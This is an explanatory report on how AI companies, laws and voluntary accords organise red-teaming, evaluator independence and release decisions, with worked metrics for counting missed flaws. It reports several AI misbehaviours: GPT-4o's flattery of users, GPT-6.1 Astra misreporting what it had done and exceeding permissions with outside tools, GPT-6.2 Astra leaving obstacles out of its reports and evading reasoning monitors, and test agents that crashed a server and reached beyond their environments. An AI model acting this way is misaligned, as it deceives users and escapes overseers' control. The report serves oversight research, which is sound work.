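In this case, testers noticed a problem at least vaguely and reported it, but the people who made the release decision overruled them. The testers were model designers, close to development, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they softened their concerns to please a manager, so moving them to another department would not obviously have helped. A separate team might have thought to test for sycophancy, but it would still have had to persuade the same decision-makers. However, this account is OpenAI's own, and outsiders haven't seen what the testers wrote.

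The rules also gave testers no recognised way to stop a launch if they thought the model had an unpleasant personality. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI measured hallucination and deception too, but mainly to track its overall progress.

OpenAI promised to change this. It said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each release and treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model early.

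The promise has a drawback that the account doesn't measure. Experts may often feel that a new model is slightly off, and most of those models may turn out to be fine. To know how much weight these impressions deserve, OpenAI would have to record them before each launch and compare them with what happened afterwards.

### Who decides at OpenAI

The table shows who has what power over a release at OpenAI when a model might pose a severe risk.

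| Who | Power over the release |
|---|---|
| Inside and outside testers | Report findings and give advice |
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards |
| OpenAI's leadership | Approves or rejects the recommendation |
| Safety and Security Committee | Oversees the decision and can require a halt |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out most of this procedure. It covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so it would not have applied to GPT-4o's flattery. Staff write one report on what the model can do and, if the model crosses a danger threshold, a second on the safeguards and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments, judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It aims to keep its recommendations as targeted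 and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

Testers therefore have influence through the evidence they supply, but no vote. They have some protection against a manager who hides their results, because employees can request a summary of the tests and of the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information.

The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to acknowledge this publicly, judge that the overall risk did not rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. A company could therefore accept a known fault because of a competitor's release, even if its own testers considered the fault as serious as before.

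Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has added safety cases to its reviews. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases can help testers because they require developers to show that a model is safe, where previously a tester might have had to show that it was dangerous. They will make a difference only if someone is prepared to reject a weak one. In September 2026, OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, the company listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

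The Safety and Security Committee of the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation has the clearest power to stop a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more information had delayed a model on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back. This is good evidence that the committee uses its power, although the public doesn't know which models it delayed or why.

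The same group doubts that the committee can examine OpenAI closely. The committee's members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that they have their own staff. They can only stop a model over a problem they know about, so they depend on what the company tells them. As of September, Kolter was the only member of the foundation's board who did not also sit on the company's board.

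### The models OpenAI held back and released

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers raised concerns, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pressed on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

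In a statement to CBS News, quoted in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and having it persist when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. A development team judged mainly on how many tasks its model completes might have called this an improvement.

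The decision is consistent with OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode, since a problem with the model's behaviour stopped a release. But this time the model had done badly on formal tests, so the case doesn't show whether OpenAI would now act on a feeling that something was wrong. Waiting was also fairly easy, because GPT-6 Astra had come out less than a month earlier.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. The new model still had known faults. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's disclosure that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. The new model was also better, in some tests, at evading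 software that monitors its written reasoning.

OpenAI evidently judged these remaining risks acceptable. It may have been right, because the new model's faults could be much milder and the company had strengthened its safeguards. Publishing the faults also let customers take precautions. But outsiders could assess the decision more easily if OpenAI had said in advance how much dishonesty would block a release.

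### Stopping a model before release

A tester may need to stop a test or a training run long before anyone considers a launch. Not For Private Gain, drawing on OpenAI's disclosures, describes a missed opportunity before the Hugging Face break-in, when a finding reached people who could recommend a halt but they misjudged its severity. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's incident responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.

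According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), automated monitors at OpenAI look for signs such as unauthorised access or data theft. If they report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If the teams can't, the company now expects them to pause the activity. Uncertainty is therefore enough to justify a pause, whereas the engineers who worried about Columbia's damaged wing had to prove that the shuttle was in danger.

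The rule applies to training and tests in which the company's more capable models use tools. It depends on the monitors noticing the problem, and OpenAI has acknowledged that the software that reads its models' reasoning was not running on the tests that led to the break-in. The research team also helps decide whether an alarm is false, and it has the most to lose from a pause. A 30-minute limit at least makes it harder to put off a decision.

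### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Stress-Testing team can also only advise the two officials who decide whether to release a model, at least under the earlier policy that the team's head described. Its objections may give them a reason to delay the model. METR can't delay a release either, but it can embarrass Anthropic by publishing its disagreement.

Google DeepMind's published commitments deal more with when to halt work than with who is responsible for halting it. An early version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared Google DeepMind's policy with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. All three companies set conditions under which they would halt development or deployment if their safeguards proved inadequate. They were less definite about accountability, and said they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

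A condition of this kind gives a tester's evidence more weight, because a bad enough result should lead to a halt regardless of the launch schedule. But someone has to judge whether the result is bad enough and whether the safeguards make up for it, and if that person is also responsible for the release date, the tester is still only giving advice.

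## What separation do laws, standards and agreements ask for?

None of the main laws, standards and agreements on frontier AI requires a company's own red team to report to someone outside the development team. The European Union's code of practice comes closest. Under one approved way of complying, the executive responsible for risk assessments does not also run research or products.

| Text | Legal force | Who has to be separate from the developers |
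|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | None | An outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter, July 2025 | Voluntary, but one way to meet binding duties | Outside evaluators, with exceptions, and one executive if the company takes the approved route |
| California's SB 53, in effect from January 2026 | Binding | Nobody, but the company must describe how it uses outsiders |
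| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Binding once in effect | Nobody, on much the same terms |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, 2023 | None | Some of the assessors |

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four layers of controls and audits:

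1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team ensures that these controls are working as intended "and that any issues are remediated".
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company remedies any problems.

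The clause on hacking followed incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in which models reached beyond their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

The second layer makes one team responsible for both checking and repair. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, takes this to mean that the team fixes any issues, in which case it would judge its own repairs. But "ensure" could also mean that the team makes the developers do the repairs, a power most testers in AI companies lack. The accord doesn't specify which is meant or whom the team reports to. OpenAI could therefore comply by nominating testers who work under its vice president of research and safety, and Google could comply by nominating the group it moved to global affairs.

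The third layer does require separation, because the assessor must come from outside the company. But the assessor has to check whether the controls work as the company intended. A filter built to block 40 known jailbreaks works as intended if it blocks those 40, and an auditor could confirm that from test records without attacking anything. An evaluator who red-teamed the model would probably learn more, but either approach would satisfy the accord.

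The accord also doesn't define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. An assessor might even have helped design the controls under review. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so she would gain from stricter standards, but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* finds the same gaps. The accord sets no qualifications for auditors and no testing methods, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the results. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that the government won't appoint an auditor and that the companies will work out standards among themselves.

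The accord is not legally binding, although Trump called it "morally binding". It carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. The task force that Trump created in October to coordinate federal AI policy has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on the board committee is weaker: according to the White House statement quoted by CNA, each company "will aim" to convene one by the same day. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that there is no deadline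 for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet every deadline before any external testing has taken place.

A company could formally satisfy the whole accord by giving an existing safety team a new mandate, hiring an auditor with a narrow brief and sending the reports to an existing committee of directors. None of this would change anyone's power over a release. It might still do some good, because directors who have received a written warning can't easily claim later that they didn't know.

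### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or people losing control of a model. The code of practice is one optional way to meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The European Commission could start enforcing the duties from 2 August 2026, for example by demanding access to a model or ordering its recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

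The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. This division closely resembles the three lines model with a board above it. Every signatory must assign all four parts clearly but may distribute them to suit its own structure.

The approved route is stricter. The code presumes that a company has met this requirement if it does the following, with some allowances for small firms:

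- A board committee or similar body oversees how the company manages risk.
- The executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work, which includes conducting risk assessments. This person must not also be responsible for research or product development.
- Someone such as a head of internal audit tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate.

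OpenAI's current reporting structure seems to fit this badly. Its head of safety reports to a vice president who is also responsible for research, so if she is the executive in charge of risk assessments, the company can't rely on the presumption. It could name a different executive for the purpose or argue that its own arrangement is suitable, and neither would require it to move any testers.

A company that took the approved route could still leave its red team where it was. Samwald and colleagues list red-teaming among the methods of evaluating a model, and evaluation is part of assessing risk. But the rule about separation applies to the executive, and it doesn't require the people who carry out the attacks to work for that executive. A chief risk officer could base an assessment entirely on findings from embedded testers, after the testers' boss had already persuaded them to lower the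 ratings.

The code's examples of a healthy risk culture include incentives and "sufficient independence" for staff who assess and mitigate risks, and anonymous surveys showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns. Because these are only examples, a company could probably do without any one of them.

The rules on outside evaluators are firmer. To count as independent, an evaluator must not depend on the company financially, operationally or for management, and must reach its conclusions free from the company's control. METR takes no money from AI companies, so it should easily meet the financial requirement. Accenture is harder to judge, because a fee from Anthropic hardly makes a company of Accenture's size dependent, but it might make Faculty, Accenture's AI business, dependent if the contract supplied most of Faculty's revenue.

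A signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market, including any available reports from outside evaluators. If it used no outside evaluators, it must justify that choice. After release, it must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version of the model, to that version's written reasoning, and to a version with as few safeguards as possible. There is an exception for models that are no riskier than one already judged safe. The signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. By comparison, the outsiders who tested OpenAI's models before release in 2025 needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

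The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. This works a little like the back-checks on Gujarat's pollution auditors, since an official can judge from the samples whether the company has described its results fairly, whoever ran the tests. But the samples come only from tests the company chose to run, so they won't reveal dangers that nobody tested for.

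### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risks, including their use of third parties to assess those risks and their internal governance. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require them to use any. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly third-party audits, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

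SB 53 is unusual because it binds a company to the framework the company itself has written. If a company promises in its framework that a separate team will retest every repair, it could be fined up to $1 million for skipping a retest. This makes a published promise stronger than a commitment in the White House accord. The risk of a fine also gives the company's lawyers a reason to promise as little as possible, and the company can rewrite its framework later if it publishes the change with a justification.

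SB 53 helps embedded testers most by protecting whistleblowers, specifically employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may take a concern to the state's attorney general or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give them an anonymous reporting channel and regularly tell directors what is reported through it. A tester whose manager has suppressed a finding can therefore report it to someone else without having to work in a separate department. The protection covers only catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53 itself, so it probably wouldn't apply to a tester who reports that a chatbot leaks private mail.

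Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. Like SB 53, the act lets companies decide who does the testing and whom the testers work for. From 1 January 2027, when it is due to take effect, large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and may ask better questions than a company would ask itself.

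METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how one document could serve several regulators. METR based this model framework for an imaginary developer mainly on the EU code, but also on SB 53. It includes a section on defining responsibilities. A company that follows the EU's approved route could publish the same division of duties in California, which would make it enforceable there too.

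Both state laws face federal opposition. An executive order from December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI*. The order cannot repeal a state law; only a court or Congress could do that. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection.

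### NIST's advice on assessors

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework recommends that regular assessments involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both. It also considers it good practice to separate the people who build a model from those who verify and validate it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for revising the framework, but the passages it wanted removed concern misinformation, diversity and climate change.

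This is the most direct answer in the five texts to the question of who should test, but a company can easily satisfy it. An engineer who built the previous model and has the same boss as the current developers qualifies, because she did not work on "the system". She might well notice things that its developers missed, but she would have the same reasons as they do to withhold a finding. NIST's advice therefore secures part of what the National Academies call technical independence, but leaves managerial and financial independence up to the company.

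NIST's advice is voluntary, but SB 53 requires large developers to explain how their frameworks incorporate national standards. A developer that ignores the advice may therefore have to defend that choice in public.

### Should rules prescribe the structure?

One argument for leaving structure to companies is that nobody knows which structure works best, so a law that required a particular one could lock in a mistake, such as cutting testers off from the unreleased models they need to see. Another is that AI changes quickly; Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Desai adds that smaller developers may not be able to afford an elaborate assurance process.

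The argument for prescribing separation starts with the fact that companies can easily change their own arrangements. Neither OpenAI nor Google needed anyone's permission for its 2026 reorganisation. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Competition adds to the problem, because a company that lets its testers delay a model may lose customers to one that doesn't, whereas a common rule would constrain both.

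National Law Review suggests a compromise in which the government sets minimum requirements for governance, including auditor independence, and leaves the technical details to companies and evaluators. This seems sensible, since a rule about who may overrule a tester will probably stay useful longer than a list of attacks to try. But governance rules are also the easiest to satisfy on paper, and the Pentagon's testing office kept its formal independence in 2025 while losing much of its staff. A rule on independence would therefore also have to cover staff, money, information and computing power. The EU code lists all four, but specifies only that the amounts be "appropriate".

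The evidence is better for rules about outside assessors than for rules about internal reporting lines, because of the Gujarat experiment. But under the White House accord, each AI company will choose its own auditor and, unless the companies arrange otherwise, pay that auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the reform.

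## How can a company give testers both independence and access?

The laws leave an AI company free to place its testers where it likes, so it can combine arrangements that have different weaknesses. The most obvious combination is to keep embedded testers in the development team throughout training and have a separate team attack the finished version before release. The embedded testers catch flaws while they are still easy to fix. The separate team assesses the flaws that remain, and its members lose nothing if the launch is delayed.

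Suppose embedded testing alone would stop 23% of serious problems before release and separate testing alone would stop 42%. If the two teams' misses are unrelated, about 45% of the problems (0.77 × 0.58) get past both, so using both teams stops about 55%. If the separate team would have stopped everything the embedded team stopped, the total stays at 42%, and the company's only gain is that some problems are fixed earlier.

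The second team needs its own managers and computing time, and developers have to stop changing the model while that team tests it, so three weeks of final testing can delay the launch by three weeks. Each team may also become less careful because it expects the other to catch problems. An embedded tester may leave a doubtful case for the separate team, while the separate team assumes that somebody dealt with anything so basic months ago.

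The company must also decide whether to show the separate team what the embedded testers have already found. The UK and US government testers saved weeks because they knew which weaknesses Anthropic had recorded. But METR saw an internal review early, which made its later agreement with that review less informative. The separate team could first search for a week without the list of known flaws, hand in its findings, then read the list and spend the remaining time on the gaps. It will rediscover some known flaws, but the duplicates help the company estimate how many flaws both teams missed.

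### Rotation and budgets

A company can keep a separate testing team's knowledge current by lending it developers for six months or a year. A developer who expects to go back has a reason to stay on good terms with their old boss, so the company should guarantee the return job in advance and let the head of testing write that year's performance review. Developers on loan should not test features they helped to build.

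Rotating testers does little by itself. Gujarat's old audit rules required factories to rotate audit firms, yet false readings stayed common, presumably because each factory also chose the next firm.

Testers who report outside the development team also need a separate budget. AI testers are often short of computing power because developers want the same chips. In the weeks before a launch, whoever allocates the chips decides how much testing happens. A company could reserve a fixed share for its testers at the start of each year and automatically send them every saved copy of the model, so they never have to ask the development team for one. Some of the reserved chips will sit idle in quiet months, which is a real expense. But a separate reporting line is of little use without resources, as the 2025 cuts at the Pentagon's testing office suggest.

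### Held-out tests at Google

Google has used held-out tests since its first Gemini models. Its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes two sets of safety tests. The model team runs one set during development, and a group outside that team runs the other, called assurance evaluations, to inform the release decision. This group shares its high-level findings with the developers but withholds the prompts. Google moved its responsibility team to global affairs in September 2026, after the report came out, so the group may now be in a different part of the company.

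Suppose a model fails 30 of 200 hidden prompts, mostly because it obeys instructions planted in documents. The testers tell the developers about this weakness but show them none of the 30 prompts. The developers then have to write their own examples and repair the weakness more broadly. If the model later does better on the hidden prompts, the improvement is decent evidence that the repair works on attacks the developers haven't seen.

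But vague findings are harder to reproduce and easier to dispute. The testers could hand over five of the failed prompts and remove them from the test, but they would have to keep writing replacements.

Developers can also learn from a hidden test by taking it many times. Suppose 20 versions of a model would each fail 10% of prompts in the long run, and the company tries each one on the same 200 hidden prompts. By luck alone, the best-scoring version will probably fail only about 6%, so it will look safer than the others even though it isn't. Testers can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts, or by keeping a second set of prompts for the version the company intends to release.

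A held-out test still covers only the dangers its writers thought of. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to get results that apply much beyond the settings tested. A separate team therefore also needs time for open-ended attacks.

### Outside evaluators with desks in the company

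A company can also combine independence and access by having outside evaluators work on its premises, as Anthropic promised to do in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says these evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. As a precedent, Amodei cites banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

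Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's six-person team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

CNA describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact passages, but the evaluators may dispute the redactions in public. The third tier, which includes METR, adds employee-like access. The tiers let Anthropic try out an unfamiliar organisation before trusting it with more access. But an evaluator that hopes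 to move up has a reason to be agreeable on its first assignment, when Anthropic can also refuse to let it publish.

Six people may be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He points out that large banks get teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff. This is one consultant's opinion, but it describes a real limit, because access to documents doesn't help testers who have no time to read them.

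When Anthropic brought in Accenture, it acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a deadline of 15 December 2026 for a proposal on how governments can support deeper access, including who funds evaluators, what they need to see and how to protect their independence. In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

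#### Funding and capture

METR relies on donations, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, according to its list of updates. AI companies don't pay METR, but they have given it access and tokens (units of model use), which it also uses for its own research and engineering, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. An evaluator funded by donations still depends on companies for access, because a company that dislikes one review can choose not to invite it back.

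Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that governments require the largest developers to use outside evaluators. According to The Decoder, these evaluators would have no financial ties to the developer, and a rating and assignment system would stop companies from choosing a lenient one. Assignment was part of the Gujarat reform, so this proposal has better evidence behind it than most. Accenture would be hard to fit into such a system because Anthropic chose and pays it. Few evaluators are qualified, so an assigning body would also have few to choose from for now.

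*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists less obvious ways for a company to gain influence over its evaluators. An evaluator may come to rely on repeat contracts with one company. Its staff may hold shares they cannot yet sell from an earlier job at an AI company, or may hope for a job at the company they are evaluating. Sharing an office probably adds to the company's influence, since people who spend time together tend to become friends. A company could require evaluators to disclose their holdings and wait a year before joining its staff. A longer ban would protect independence better but might deter the few people who can do the work.

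#### Secrets and publication

Companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to their rivals. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the measures under discussion in October included having company staff watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Having staff watch would discourage employees from speaking frankly, and the bar would make evaluators more dependent on a single company.

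Anthropic seems to use milder measures with METR. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, and that METR's embedded team does not share its work with other METR staff, including those on other Anthropic projects. The worry about leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR (2026) says it escalates security alerts still unresolved after 12 hours and has its security tested at least once a year.

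Publication has caused more argument. People who spoke to Reuters said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI denied wanting the right to approve full reports and said that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

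Under OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

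These terms protect Apollo's written conclusions better than they protect an employee with a concern. Evaluators must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with someone who contacts them but isn't on the company's approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, but an embedded tester whose manager has talked her into a milder rating is unlikely to speak up if the company will know she did. The day before Anthropic announced METR's access, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, as CNA reported. Such interviews would largely solve this problem.

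The redactions in METR's November report on Anthropic leave the public relying on METR's judgement more than is ideal, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) noted. A second evaluator with the same access could read the redacted evidence and publish only whether it agrees with METR.

### Measuring whether an arrangement works

The number of findings is a poor measure of testing quality, because it also rises when a model has more flaws or when testers split one flaw into several reports. Four other measures are more useful, though each can mislead.

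Planting known faults is the most direct way to measure what share of faults testers catch. If they catch 12 of 20, the best estimate is that they catch 60% of faults of that kind, but with only 20 faults, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The planted faults also have to be as subtle as the real ones, or the score will be too high.

Escapes are the most important failures, but they are rare and are discovered late. A company that averages four a year will have two or fewer in about one year out of four by chance, so one good year after a reorganisation is weak evidence that the reorganisation helped. The count also depends on how thoroughly the company searches for escapes, as Anthropic learned when it searched its old test records.

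Changes in severity ratings between the draft and the final report can reveal pressure on testers. METR published both the original and the updated version of its review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report, with an appendix on the differences. A company can track changes internally by recording each finding's first rating, every later rating, and who asked for each change. Some downgrades will be correct, but if most of them come in the last week before a launch, someone uninvolved should re-rate a random sample without seeing the earlier ratings. Testers who expect an argument may soften their first draft, which this record would not show.

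Time to repair should be measured from the first report to a successful retest, and it should include findings that are still open. If developers fix ten easy flaws in two days each and leave two serious ones open for six months, the average for completed repairs is only two days. A short repair time can also mean that the developers only blocked the wording that testers reported.

### Estimating the flaws nobody found

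None of these measures tells a company how many real flaws remain before release. Software engineers estimate this from the overlap between two inspections, with the same method that ecologists use to count fish. It is called capture-recapture, and its formula is:

N = n1 × n2 / m

Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of flaws each team found, m is the number both found, and N is the estimated total.

Suppose one team finds 40 serious flaws, another finds 25, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws, so its 25 should be about a quarter of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 100. Together the teams know of 55 (40 + 25 − 10), which leaves about 45 that nobody has found. The estimate is rough. The usual correction for small samples gives a total of about 96, with a 95% range of roughly 60 to 130, so between 5 and 75 flaws might remain.

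Shared blind spots can make the estimate far too low. Suppose the teams again find 40 and 25 flaws, but 20 are on both lists. The estimate falls to 50, and since the teams have found 45 between them, only five seem to remain. That could be right, but the teams could also get this result if the system had 100 serious flaws, half of which appeared only in languages that neither team tests. Both teams would then be searching for the same 50 flaws, and even if they worked independently, they would on average have 40 × 25 / 50 = 20 in common. The estimate would be correct for those 50 flaws but would leave out the 50 that neither team could find.

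| | No shared blind spot | Half the flaws invisible to both teams |
|---|---|---|
| Real number of flaws | 100 | 100 |
| First team finds | 40 | 40 |
| Second team finds | 25 | 25 |
| Both find | 10 | 20 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 50 |
| Known flaws | 55 | 45 |
| Flaws that really remain | 45 | 55 |

A company can't tell from the counts alone whether the system has fewer faults or the two teams share a blind spot. Planting some faults in other languages would help, because if both teams miss all of them, they probably share that blind spot.

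The estimate can also be too high. If one team attacks mostly with text and the other mostly with pictures, they may have only two flaws in common, and the formula gives 500. Two different jailbreaks may also exploit the same weakness, so somebody outside both teams should decide which reports describe the same flaw.

### A trial of separation

A company that moves its testers usually changes their boss, budget and access together. A trial could isolate the effect of the boss by holding the rest constant. It might work like this:

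1. A small group that answers to neither developers nor testers plants ten serious faults in a test copy of each system, some in the model and some in its filters and tools. It records how severe each one is.
2. The company draws lots to decide which testers report to the head of development and which to a separate head of testing. Whoever they report to also writes their annual review and sets their bonus.
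3. A second draw gives half of each group full access to saved copies, training records and engineers. The other half gets only the finished system.
4. All the teams have the same number of people, hours and tools, and the same computing power.
5. Developers and managers treat every finding as real until the release meeting. The planting group then reveals its list, and the company makes sure that no test copy goes into use.

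The main result would be the share of planted faults that reach the release meeting with the right severity rating. Comparing the two reporting lines among testers with the same access would show the effect of separation. Comparing all four groups would show whether separation helps only when testers have good access. If testers privately recorded each finding before discussing it with their boss, the trial could also distinguish flaws they missed from flaws they played down. However, keeping the record might make them more candid.

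The trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 55%, it would need about 170 planted faults under each reporting line, assuming the faults were independent. But the same team looks for every fault in a system, so results within a system are correlated. Even a modest correlation (0.1) would nearly double the number of faults needed, which would take about 65 systems in total. That is probably too many for one company in a year, so several would have to pool their results. AI testers could work through that many systems quickly, but they have no bonus or career to worry about, so testing with them could not show how a change of boss affects people.

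The assignments would also have to last until the next annual review, because a tester who will return to her old boss in two weeks has little to fear from the new one. Each team would then test several systems under the same boss, so its results would be less independent of one another and the trial would have to be even larger. The company also couldn't hide the trial from the head of development, who might avoid pressuring testers while it lasted, making separation look less useful than it is.
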